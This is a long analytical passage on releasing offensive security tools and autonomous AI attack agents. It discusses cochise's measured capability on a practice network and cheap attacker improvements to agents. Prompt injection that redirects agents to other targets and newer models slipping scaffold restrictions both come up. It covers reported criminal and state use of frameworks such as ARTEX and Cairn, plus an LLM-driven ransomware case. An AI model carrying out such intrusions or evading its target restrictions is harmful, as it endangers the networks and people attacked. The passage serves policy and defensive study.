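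Supporters replied that defenders cannot test their systems without these tools. To find out whether its monitoring would notice an intruder, a company has to have someone behave like one. Large companies could build or buy the tools they need, but small ones depend on free ones. Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020) summarises this side's further arguments that public tools help new researchers learn and help defenders prepare for newly discovered techniques. Litvak adds that the tools bring people into an industry short of trained staff.

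Both arguments can be true. The disagreement is about what criminals and defenders would do if the tools were not public. Criminals could buy tools from underground sellers, as they already did with credential stealers, but some might not be able to afford them. Defenders could use vetted commercial products, but this would be hardest for the small organisations and students whom supporters had in mind.

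Several proposals fell between releasing everything and releasing nothing. In one, the author would hold back a new tool while security companies learned to detect it. This borrows from coordinated disclosure, where the wait usually ends with a patch. But many attack tools misuse features that a system needs in order to work, and no patch will remove those. The delay then helps only if someone is building detection in the meantime, so the author has to show them the tool.

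Another proposal was to publish detection rules with the tool. Defenders can use rules written in YARA, a widely used format, to search files for patterns that identify a tool. The tool's developer is well placed to write these rules and can have them ready on the day of release, which matters if attackers try new modules within a day, as Ramirez-Silva and Dacier found.

Litvak suggested designing tools to be easier to recognise. His example was Mimikatz, which attackers use to move through Windows networks. It can generate a "ticket", a digital pass to a network, that by default lasts ten years, which is conspicuously strange. An attacker who understands the code can change the number, but many don't. Attackers who paste in code without understanding it are also the ones a ready-made tool helps most.

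Rules can catch stronger groups too. *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* (Litvak, 2020) proposed building rules from the tools' public source code. Litvak favoured patterns in the compiled code because they are harder to disguise than pieces of text. In June 2020 Intezer searched for programs that used the public library MemoryModule and found many samples of the Lazarus group's tools that security products had almost entirely missed. Supporters of release can fairly claim this as a benefit, since Intezer could study the library only because it was public, though critics can answer that Lazarus could use it for the same reason.

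Litvak also recommended making tools more complicated, because attackers had avoided the difficult ones. This would deter some of the students and small organisations that supporters of free tools wanted to help. It may also be less effective today, because a user can ask a language model to explain the code.

The last proposal was to sell only to vetted buyers, as Fortra does with Cobalt Strike. Vetting fails once a copy leaks, as Cobalt Strike did, and a leak becomes more likely as a tool gains customers. But the owner can still respond to a leak. Fortra changed later versions to defeat the known cracking methods and could go to court over the stolen copies.

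### Judging the effect of release

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Metasploit had stayed private. Misuse is also easier to count than benefits, because it leaves malware samples and control servers for security companies to find, while the benefits are largely break-ins that never happened. Litvak said that he still lacked "hard data for the benefits" of public tools. Hardly anyone has measured these benefits, so the lack of data is a poor reason to assume they are small. Counts of misuse don't measure the harm that release caused either, because some of the attackers would have found another tool.

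The action against Cobalt Strike is the closest thing to an experiment, since it took a popular tool away from many attackers at once. Sliver's rise suggests that some of the demand moved to other tools. To learn whether the action reduced harm, researchers would have to compare how attacks changed among groups that lost access and among similar groups that had never relied on Cobalt Strike. Server counts don't measure harm, because one server may direct an attack on a hospital while another is idle.

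The evidence is more useful for deciding how to release a tool than whether to release it. Attackers can adopt a new tool within a day, so detection rules published a month later will miss the first attacks. Attackers also prefer tools that are easy to use, so a polished interface and training videos may increase misuse more than a description of the technique does. Authors who expect to need some control later have to choose a restrictive licence before the first download, because they can't withdraw permission already given under an open-source licence.

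## How does an attack agent differ from an older attack tool?

The developer of an attack agent can't list everything it is able to do at release, whereas Metasploit's developers could, because somebody had written each module. Happe and colleagues argue that this is one of three differences between agents and older tools, and that the customs for releasing older tools therefore don't fully cover agents.

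According to Happe and colleagues, three limits made older attack tools manageable. A tool had a fixed set of actions, its configuration confined the effects to a chosen target, and only people with some skill could run it and interpret the results. Earlier tools had broken one limit or another, but the remaining limits could compensate. They argue that agents break all three at once, which they believe no earlier class of attack tool had done.

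### Behaviour

The closest older comparison is a fuzzer, a program that feeds malformed input to software to see what makes it fail. Nobody can predict what a fuzzer will find, but it only outputs a list of failures. A person has to turn one of those failures into an attack, whereas an agent acts on what it finds.

In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) tested the agent cochise on GOAD, a practice network of Windows servers with deliberate weaknesses. In preliminary tests, the agent installed a large vulnerability scanner and began a database update that can take up to six hours, so the researchers had to forbid this in the prompt. In later runs, it read files it found on shared drives and picked out a password, which conventional scanners don't do.

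An attack agent such as cochise differs in kind from an older tool because it can run any command on its attacking machine, so a reviewer has no finite list of actions to check. Happe and colleagues compare building an agent to teaching students how to do penetration testing. Randomness is a less important difference, since older exploits can also fail unpredictably or crash the target, and an agent's results may be fairly stable overall. Happe and Cito found that after six two-hour runs, further runs revealed no new accounts or leads.

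### Impact

Older tools can also cause unintended damage. Nessus, a program that scans machines for known flaws, can disrupt fragile control equipment in a power plant. But few people have access to such equipment, and professional testers agree beforehand on which systems they may test. Metasploit attacks the target its operator selects.

An agent also starts with a target, but the only thing restricting it to that target may be a sentence in its prompt. Cochise's prompt listed the addresses it could attack and those it had to leave alone. A model can misread or ignore such an instruction. Outsiders can also redirect an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model will read. Happe and colleagues give the example of a website containing instructions for a visiting agent to attack another site.

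Good engineering can restore much of this limit. The scaffold can check each command before running it, and researchers can keep the target network offline. These measures help a careful operator avoid accidents, but an attacker can delete them from open-source code. Agents still seem to differ from older tools in degree. The worms Culp complained about in 2001 had no AI model, yet they reached machines that their authors had never individually chosen.

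### Users

Metasploit let people use exploits they didn't understand, but they still had to choose a module and interpret the result, both of which an agent can do for them. Happe and colleagues worry that newcomers will skip the long training that teaches professionals the field's ethics as well as its techniques. Agents may also let attackers use the difficult tools that Litvak found them avoiding, since the model can operate those tools for them.

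Users still need some skill or help, though. Cochise starts on a machine inside the target network, as if the attacker had already broken in, and doesn't cover how an attacker would get there. Agents continue a trend that Metasploit began, so this too is a difference of degree.

The argument is about the combination of changes, so not every change has to be new. Metasploit also had a wide audience, but defenders could study each module and write a rule to detect it. They can't collect an agent's commands in advance in the same way, so an agent's wide audience matters more. This argument is conceptual, and Happe and colleagues don't measure how much protection defenders lose.

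The argument is also weaker when a company hosts the model, because the provider's safeguards limit what agents do and who can use them. It is stronger for open-weight models, and Happe and colleagues cite recent work in which small models running on local hardware achieved competitive results.

### No single vendor to warn

The developer of a general-purpose agent has no single vendor to warn, and so no patch to wait for. In 2025, for example, Cochise's most common technique was attacking passwords, followed by searching for shared folders, and it did both in every run that Happe and Cito analysed. No vendor can release a patch that removes every weak password or carelessly shared file. The administrators of each affected network would have to fix these weaknesses, and a researcher can't warn them all privately.

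The nearest equivalent to a vendor is the model's provider, which can change how a hosted model responds to all customers. In three of the 54 papers Happe and Cito audited, the authors had contacted a provider about dangerous capabilities they had observed. But a provider can change only its own models, and users can run the same scaffold with a competitor's model.

### How a released agent improves

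A published exploit usually becomes less useful as people install the patch, whereas an agent improves when its users swap in a better model. Cochise uses a software library that makes the swap easy. The 16- to 25-fold improvement reported for cochise is the most striking evidence, but its source is hard to trace. Happe and colleagues cite the cochise paper for the figure. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026), the version prepared for an October 2026 conference, doesn't contain it, though its results allow a rough check.

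In 2025, cochise used OpenAI's o1 to plan and GPT-4o to carry out the plan. It compromised an average of 1.8 accounts in each two-hour run, or about 0.9 an hour. The 2026 paper reports 15.77 accounts an hour with Google's Gemini-3-Flash, roughly 17 times the earlier rate, and 37.75 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, just over 40 times the earlier rate. Gemini's improvement falls within the reported range, but Opus's is well above it.

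Neither multiple measures the effect of the model alone, because Happe and Cito had also changed the scaffold, adding a component that stores findings and replacing the library that connects to models. Counting accounts can also exaggerate progress, because an agent that takes over a domain controller, the server that manages a network's accounts, can collect many credentials at once. The researchers ran each newer model only five times, and the rates varied by about half their average.

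The newer models' training data may also include material from the test, since GOAD and the logs of cochise's earlier runs are public. In 2025 Happe and Cito looked for attacks that seemed to rely on memorized answers and found none, but the 2026 paper reports no such check for the newer models.

Still, cochise clearly became much more capable. With either newer model, it took over at least one of GOAD's three domains (separately managed parts of the network) in every run. It took over all three in three runs out of five. The fairest comparison is between the two newer models because they used the same scaffold. Opus compromised accounts about 2.4 times as fast as Gemini, and anyone with access to both models could get a similar speedup by switching from Gemini to Opus.

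In Happe and Cito's audit, only nine of the 54 papers mentioned that future models would affect the prototype, mostly as a benefit. Only two acknowledged that better models would also increase the potential for abuse. Happe and Cito want ethics statements to explain how model improvements could change the analysis of harms.

### What attackers can improve themselves

Attackers can also improve an agent without waiting for a better model. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much they could gain with a small computing budget and no outside help. The researchers combined an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, with an existing scaffold. They tested it on capture-the-flag tasks, puzzles in which the solver proves success by finding a hidden piece of text. Their hypothetical attacker could change five things:

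- the number of attempts at each task
- the number of steps allowed in each attempt
- the prompt, which the model revised after each failure
- the model's weights, which the researchers trained further on 33 of the agent's own successful runs
- the scaffold's workflow, which the model redesigned over several rounds

The budget was eight GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100, a powerful AI chip, and cost less than $36. The original agent solved an average of 58% of the 36 test tasks in one attempt. Within the budget, the attacker could raise the success rate by more than 40%, from 58% to above about 81%, and revising the prompt worked best.

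Much of the benefit comes from being able to try again. An attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked, and one success may be enough. Wei and colleagues ran each task 12 times to estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If the agent succeeded in c of the 12 runs, the estimate is 1 − C(12 − c, k) / C(12, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a task the agent solved in 3 runs, the estimated chance is 25% with one attempt and about 75% with four.

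On a small budget, most of the gains depended on repeated attempts, which attackers can't always make. They can work on a copied file as often as they like, but a live system may lock an account or alert its owner after a failure. The tasks also came from a competition for high-school students, so the same $36 might buy much less improvement against a company's network. But real attackers could use methods that the study excluded, such as giving the agent a web browser or correcting its prompts by hand.

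These results weaken a common defence of publication. Happe and colleagues report that authors often describe their prototypes as too ineffective for real attacks. That claim covers only the model, prompt and number of attempts tested. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the attempts and steps until performance stops improving, and showing that it has. This would make the claim more convincing for the tested model, but the claim still wouldn't cover future models.

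In 2025, Cochise obtained at least one valid credential in every run, even though 35.9% of its commands were invalid.

### Does the scaffold add much?

The effect of better models is also a strong argument for publishing scaffolds. If an agent's capability comes almost entirely from the model, attackers who have the model gain little from someone else's scaffold. Withholding the scaffold would then do little to prevent attacks, and it would make research harder to check and compare.

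Happe and Cito make this argument about cochise, whose scaffold is only 630 lines of Python. They attribute its offensive capability to the models. The core code of the three other agents they examined ranges from 1,822 to 9,100 lines, although the shortest relies on a large commercial program that they didn't count. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), a study of another agent, describes cochise as "relying entirely on the model's own judgment for validation", so the scaffold doesn't independently check the model's conclusions.

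A thin scaffold was enough to take over a whole practice network in most runs. Happe and Cito also observe that simpler scaffolds replaced complex ones in their field as models improved. An attacker could probably get a capable model to write a few hundred lines of code, if its safeguards allowed that. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, even a fairly small model found ways to improve its own workflow.

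But other evidence suggests that scaffolds still matter. Happe and Cito also tried mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold for general programming work, on GOAD. It carried out the initial exploitation but didn't progress to a multi-stage attack. They note that, unlike cochise, it lacks a way to manage long tasks. This was a pilot test with one model, so a newer model might not need the extra help.

Scaffolds may help small models more than large ones. Happe and Cito cite earlier work in which added structure improved small models' performance on attacks across several machines. Attackers can run many of these models on their own hardware, where no provider can monitor their use. A published scaffold could therefore add much more to these hard-to-control models than to the best hosted ones, which it might improve only a little.

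Happe and Cito also expect criminals to benefit less than researchers and defenders from cochise's readable code, because criminals usually choose off-the-shelf tools over building their own. This is only weakly reassuring, because cochise becomes an off-the-shelf tool once it is on GitHub, and Litvak found attackers at every skill level using public code.

### Separating the scaffold from the model

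Experiments could settle much of this disagreement. Happe and colleagues ask authors to name the exact models they used and test at least two, so that readers can tell the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Testing two models in one scaffold shows how much performance depends on the model, but not how much the scaffold adds, because every test includes it.

To measure that, authors would also have to run each model in a basic scaffold that attackers can already get. The smallest useful experiment tests a strong model and a small open-weight model, each in both the new scaffold and the basic one. All four combinations need the same targets and budget, with enough runs to average out luck.

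Suppose the strong model takes over eight of ten test networks with either scaffold, while the small model takes over one with the basic scaffold and five with the new one. Publishing the new scaffold would then help people using the small model a lot, but add little for those using the strong one. An experiment that tested only the strong model would miss the small model's improvement.

Happe and Cito designed cochise partly as a simple baseline for comparing other agents. But GOAD is no longer a good target for such comparisons, because strong models can already take over most or all of it. If every combination of model and scaffold succeeds, researchers can't tell what the scaffold contributes. Success rates also don't measure the time and expertise that a ready-made scaffold saves. To measure that part of the uplift, researchers would have to compare people who receive the scaffold with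 similar people who have only the model and existing tools.

### Who is responsible for what an agent does?

A Metasploit user chooses the attack, so it is fairly easy to say who is responsible for it. With an agent, the user sets the goal, the tool's developer supplies the scaffold, and the model's developer supplies the model that chooses the steps.

Happe and colleagues hold the user primarily responsible. Someone who delegates a task remains responsible for the foreseeable results, just as an employer may be responsible for what an employee does. This assumes that the makers of the tool and the model haven't hidden malicious instructions or a backdoor in them.

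Other people can share responsibility with the user. Happe and colleagues draw on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's theory of distributed moral responsibility, which covers harms that result from many morally neutral actions. Under this theory, everyone who causally contributed to the outcome is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, though particular circumstances can override this. That could include researchers who published an agent for defensive purposes. Model-makers could also share responsibility, especially if they took too little care or deliberately optimised a model for harm.

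Happe and colleagues raise an objection on behalf of toolmakers. An author might build the best available protections into an agent to keep it from attacking the wrong systems. If the user later switches to a new model, or the provider upgrades the old one, the new model might get around the protections in a way that nobody could reasonably have predicted. Blaming the author would then mean judging an earlier decision by knowledge that nobody had at the time. The author still contributed to the harm, and may still have duties as the toolmaker, but deserves less blame.

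This objection is sound, but only for a narrow case. Authors may be unable to predict how a future model will escape a particular restriction, but they can predict that people will use their scaffold with better models, and many design it so that users can change the model. By 2026 they also had several years of evidence that models were improving quickly, so the objection is weaker for them than for someone who published in 2023. It also applies only to accidents, because a malicious user can remove the restrictions and doesn't need a model that can get around them.

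Each party's ability to limit future harm also depends on when it can act. Developers of open-source scaffolds, like makers of open-weight models, lose most control over their work once they release it. Happe and colleagues therefore want authors to publish a safety review with the tool, explaining which actions the scaffold blocks, which it can't block because the model is unpredictable, and how someone might modify the scaffold to cause harm.

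## Have released attack agents been used in real attacks, and how much did release add?

Attackers have used publicly released attack agents against governments, banks and technology companies. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, names five frameworks that attackers have used: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. By November 2026 the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026).

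It is much harder to find out how many of these attacks would have failed, or never happened, if the tools had stayed private.

### ARTEX

ARTEX is the best-documented case. An individual developer released it on GitHub in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The developer said it was meant for authorised testing. In *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, Greig (2026) reports that the developer, a Chinese security engineer, denied any responsibility for crimes committed with it.

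The largest known attack went through ConnectWise, which supplies IT management software. Microsoft attributed it to Storm-0940, which *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes as a state-sponsored group linked to China. The FBI says the breach gave access to the systems of more than 2,250 ConnectWise customers. In South Korea, criminals used ARTEX against financial institutions and stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. Barracuda, a security company, reported that criminals using ARTEX had broken in with a credential for a former supplier's service that Barracuda had never cancelled. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) covers all three cases and attributes the Korean breaches largely to weak security.

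The FBI says ARTEX speeds up attacks, with some intrusions taking less than three hours from first targeting to privileged access. It also says that people with minimal expertise can use ARTEX to run several complex intrusions at once. But it doesn't say how long the same attackers needed without ARTEX, so the three-hour figure doesn't measure how much ARTEX helped them.

ARTEX supplies only the scaffold, and users connect a model of their choice. The attackers' installations that investigators examined most often used DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributes this to the models' balance of capability and low cost, and to their lack of visible safeguards against this kind of work.

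The developer took ARTEX's code down on 8 October, after copies had spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, who had more reason to try ARTEX once it was in the news. Still, the takedown didn't stop the tool from spreading.

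### Cairn and the other named frameworks

Much of the evidence about Cairn comes from the web pages, or panels, that its users direct it through, because some users left theirs open to anyone. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes more than 20 open panels that were probably in malicious use. Fourteen of them seemed to belong to one Chinese-language group, which had set up more than 1,100 attack projects, mostly against organisations in the United States, Japan and Australia. A project is only an attempted break-in, but at least one project on an open panel recorded success against a major US online retailer.

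Open panels are unusually direct evidence because they show which tool the attackers used and what they asked it to do. They are also a biased sample because they leave out attackers who secured their panels. Snorre, who works for the security company NorForge, saw no obvious activity by state-sponsored groups but assumed that they would know how to do this.

In *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, Zorz (2026) reports that Chinese-speaking attackers using Cairn gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 targeted organisations. They may or may not be the group that Snorre found. Without a success rate for similar attackers who lacked Cairn, this result is little evidence of how much the tool helped.

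The evidence for the other frameworks is thinner. The security company TrendAI linked CyberStrikeAI to activity against targets in Japan, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). In September 2025, the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums claimed to be using HexStrike AI, an independent researcher's tool, against newly announced flaws in Citrix products. The same month, another security company, Straiker, reported about 10,000 downloads of Villager, which it traced to a Chinese company called Cyberspike. Forum claims and download counts don't establish that anyone carried out an attack. CISA's alert is better evidence for HexStrike, but it doesn't name Villager.

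### JadePuffer and the Thai finance ministry

Two attacks that became public in July 2026 often appear in discussions of attack agents, but neither is clear evidence about releasing one.

The cloud security company Sysdig gave the name JadePuffer to the operator of a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a victim's data and demand payment. *JADEPUFFER* (Paganini, 2026) reports Sysdig's assessment that this was the first ransomware operation that a language model had driven from beginning to end. The agent got in through a known flaw, stole credentials, moved to a second system and encrypted a database. It diagnosed a failed login in 31 seconds, but it never saved the decryption key, so paying would not have recovered the data, according to The Next Web (2026). Another security company, Expel, responded more calmly in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking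 (yet)* (2026). Without a link to a particular released framework, we can't tell from this attack what release contributed.

In the Thai case, an open-source AI agent called Hermes appears to have run much of the operation, The Record reports. Hermes could execute commands without waiting for approval, according to Security Affairs' *Thailand’s Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*. The security company Hunt.io and the researcher Bob Diachenko found nearly 600 files on a server in Hong Kong that the attackers had left open between 9 and 13 July. The files included logs from an AI agent, stolen credentials, and evidence that the attackers already had access to several systems inside Thailand's Ministry of Finance. The investigators don't know how the attackers first got in, so a person may have done that part.

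Hermes is a general-purpose assistant from the AI company Nous Research that users can easily adapt for attacks. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, studied an attacker who ran Hermes with a DeepSeek model. Hermes gave the model access to a computer and relayed the attacker's orders, while the model chose targets and wrote code. The attacker had equipped Hermes with three sets of instructions for offensive work, one that came with Hermes and two of the attacker's own.

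### No academic framework so far

None of these cases involves a framework known to come from a university. PentestGPT, which researchers presented at USENIX Security in 2024, comes closest. The security company Resecurity lists it among the tools that have made attacks easier, but *Cybercriminals Are Leveraging Autonomous AI Offensive Security Agents* (Paganini, 2026), which summarizes Resecurity's report, does not link it to any attack.

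This is mildly reassuring about the prototypes academics have released so far, since many are awkward to use and Litvak found that attackers tend to avoid such tools. The same reasoning would not apply to an academic agent as polished as ARTEX.

Investigators could also miss an academic contribution, because they recognise a framework by its panel, logs or name, and none of these would show that a hobbyist had taken the design from a conference paper. Happe and colleagues warn that other people build academic artifacts into their own work. A search for copied code, like Litvak's, could show how much of ARTEX, Cairn and related frameworks came from published research.

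### The official warnings

The FBI warned about ARTEX on 13 November 2026, and CISA issued its broader alert at the start of December. According to CISA, the frameworks let attackers work faster, reach more organisations, and try more ways into each, but don't change the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target.

The FBI broadened its earlier warning on 5 December in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because an executive order tells US agencies to use that term. The bureau calls ARTEX one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks, and describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the bureau did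 not specify which US agencies the attackers had targeted and announced no arrests.

These warnings are good evidence that attackers now use such tools routinely, but they give little evidence of how much releasing the tools contributed to the attacks. ARTEX came out shortly before the campaigns the FBI describes. Attackers also had cheap, capable models to run it with, and either the release or the models could have led to more attacks. Neither agency gave a count of incidents that researchers could compare with an earlier period.

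### What would have happened without the release?

Suppose 100 attackers use a released agent. Without it, 70 could have done the same damage with a general coding assistant, 20 would have managed only half as many attacks, and 10 wouldn't have attacked anyone. Investigators would find 100 attackers using the agent, but its release would have added only the attacks by the 10 and half of the attacks by the 20.

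Nobody knows what share of attacks use released agents, but attackers clearly have alternatives. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that a beginner breached 14 companies with general-purpose agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Attackers can also build large systems or adapt other people's. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used a system of 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries. Others may be able to buy what they need. Trellix, a security company, found a forum advertisement for APEX AI, a service that supposedly returns an attack plan for any target the customer names, though the advertisement is not evidence that the service worked.

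Many attackers may not want a complete attack agent. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) described hackers as more comfortable adding AI to their existing methods than automating an attack from scratch.

A state-sponsored group such as Storm-0940 could presumably have built its own scaffold, since cochise's is only 630 lines long. ARTEX may have saved the group some work, or helped it blend in with the tool's other users, as Metasploit did for Turla. Either would be a benefit to the attackers, but a smaller one than one might infer from the number of ConnectWise customers.

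The usual reply is that cheap, ready-made tools matter most to people who can't build their own. Culp made this argument about exploits in 2001, and the FBI now makes it about ARTEX. Amazon's threat intelligence team likewise judged that AI had significantly increased the low to medium skill of an operator in a campaign involving CyberStrikeAI.

The beginner who breached 14 companies counts against this argument, because they had little skill and didn't need a released attack agent. But they depended on model providers that can close accounts, which users of open-weight models don't. A released attack agent therefore probably adds most for unskilled people who want to avoid the large providers.

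Even those people could use Hermes or another open-source assistant. So the harm added by releasing an attack agent is the difference between what they can do with it and what they can do with the same model in the best general-purpose scaffold. Comparing the agent with a bare model would exaggerate the harm.

Investigators may already have open panels and seized servers from which they could learn whether the people using ARTEX or Cairn had attacked anyone before, and how many targets they used to handle. Finding many newcomers would support the concern about unskilled attackers, but if most users were experienced, the more important question would be how many extra victims they reached.

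### Attack compared with repair

No published study seems to measure how much a scaffold adds to a bare model in real attacks. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related question of whether AI agents are better at exploiting flaws or at repairing them.

The researchers built five software environments around flaws with no public solution, so agents could not look up the answer. Some were real flaws that the researchers had reported privately and vendors had not yet patched. An agent had up to three hours to write either an exploit or a repair, and fixed scoring programs rated the result from 0 to 1. A repair also had to leave the software working.

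Across seven combinations of model and scaffold, attack scored higher in three environments and repair in two. Attack averaged 0.36 and repair 0.19. Heldt and colleagues caution that the two tasks had different criteria for success, so the gap doesn't directly measure an advantage in capability. They also chose environments in their own areas of expertise, which may not represent software in general.

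A second test used 209 publicly known memory-safety flaws, which are errors in how a program handles memory. Here each attempt either succeeded or failed:

| Scaffold and model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.3-Codex's small lead in repair could be due to chance. In one comparison using the same scaffold, OpenCode, changing the model helped attack far more than defence. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 40 more attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more repairs, even though GPT-5.3-Codex had failed at 34 repairs and left room for a larger improvement.

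Repairs also tended not to last. After a defending agent had stopped the original exploit, another exploit worked in 92 of 524 tests, some of them on unfinished repairs. In a separate contest, where a defending agent changed the code and an attacking agent then responded, the attacker won 115 of 117 rounds. That figure overstates the attacker's success because a repair that broke the software also counted as a win for the attacker.

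All these scores measure agents working alone, not how much better a person would attack or defend with an agent's help. Every test included a scaffold, so the scores also can't show what the scaffold contributed.

### What defenders have gained

Defenders have larger documented gains outside the laboratory. According to the consultancy Ankura (2026), OpenAI reported that its tool Codex Security examined more than 1.2 million code changes in one month of testing and identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source projects. OpenAI was describing its own product, and finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. Mozilla's 423 security fixes in a month are stronger evidence because they are repairs. The public CVE list also grew by record numbers in March and April 2026. Happe and colleagues report that Linux maintainers attributed the rise in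 their own entries to better security reports and acknowledged that AI had played a part.

But Mozilla and OpenAI used companies' models and products, and could have done so even if nobody had published an attack agent. The benefits of released agents are harder to find. Snorre found many apparently legitimate penetration tests on open Cairn panels, so professionals do use that tool, although these testers put their clients at risk by leaving the results public. The FBI now advises organisations to test their networks automatically, because occasional tests by people don't prepare them for attacks at machine speed. Amazon has sold automated testing as a service since March 2026, so free agents matter mainly to organisations that can't pay for it.

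Happe and colleagues expect attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, partly because defence takes more human work. Their example is cURL, a networking tool that runs on billions of devices. Its maintainers stopped paying for vulnerability reports in early 2026 after people flooded them with worthless AI-written ones. The reports have since improved a lot, and the maintainers now spend several hours a day reading the good ones.

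## Do policies for dangerous biological research fit attack tools?

Since 2012, US biologists have worked under rules for dual-use research of concern (DURC), life-science research that someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. Under these rules, institutions and funding agencies review a risky project before it leads to a paper. Security researchers seldom face such a review before they build an attack agent, and Happe and colleagues suggest borrowing the idea.

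### The H5N1 papers

The rules followed a dispute over two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus. It had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but they had caught it from birds, and it didn't spread easily between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had made a hybrid virus that did the same. Fouchier submitted his paper to Science and Kawaoka submitted his to Nature. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects.

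In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) called these recommendations "non-binding" and announced that the government was working on a way to give the details securely to people with a legitimate need. Researchers also voluntarily stopped work on the virus. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the pause lasted until January 2013.

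The board reversed itself within four months, after the authors had presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 and revised their papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

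The members disagreed mainly about how useful Fouchier's paper would be to an attacker. The majority thought it didn't show how to make a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne in mammals, while the minority thought it did. The majority also expected that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance of natural outbreaks, and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The minority doubted that surveillance systems could detect such a virus before it spread.

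Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's in June. Michael Osterholm, a dissenting board member, complained that NIH had slanted the March meeting towards publication. NIH denied this, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. Osterholm directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP News.

By the March meeting the secure channel still didn't exist, and both sides of the board called for one. Without it, public health laboratories that could use the details cut by the journals would have had trouble getting them. A committee that recommends withholding information needs a working way to share it with the right people.

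The Dutch government instead used export controls, requiring Fouchier to get a licence before sending his manuscript abroad. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that he risked up to six years in prison if he sent it without one. He resisted, then applied for the licence and received it. His employer still challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 because he already had the licence, so it never decided whether the government could require one.

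In an interview with Arms Control Law, the Dutch biosecurity researcher Koos van der Bruggen pointed out that nobody had accused Fouchier of breaking a laboratory rule. Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. The controversy began when he wanted to publish, because the existing rules covered the escape of the virus but not the release of information about it.

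### The US policies from 2012 to 2025

The US government issued its first DURC policy in March 2012, the same week that the board reversed itself. The policy covered only projects that involved both one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, including highly pathogenic bird flu, and one of seven listed kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or a vaccine less effective. Federal agencies then judged whether each of these projects met the definition of DURC and, if so, how to reduce the risk.

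A second policy, issued in 2014, gave universities and other institutions much of this work. A researcher using a listed pathogen had to tell the institution, whose review committee assessed the project. If the committee found DURC, the institution and the funding agency agreed on a risk-mitigation plan, which could cover how the researchers would communicate their results. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal funding. In 2017, new guidance added a separate pre-funding review for research likely to create an especially dangerous pandemic pathogen.

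The government combined these reviews in May 2024 and extended them to more pathogens. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described the new policy as broader than the old rules but narrower than a proposal from the year before. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous, and called for a replacement policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order also called for a strategy to govern research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

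Reason (2025) reported in September that the order's deadlines had passed without a replacement policy. The new policy came out on 20 July 2026, so for more than a year researchers faced a pause without settled rules for resuming work.

### How the 2026 policy works

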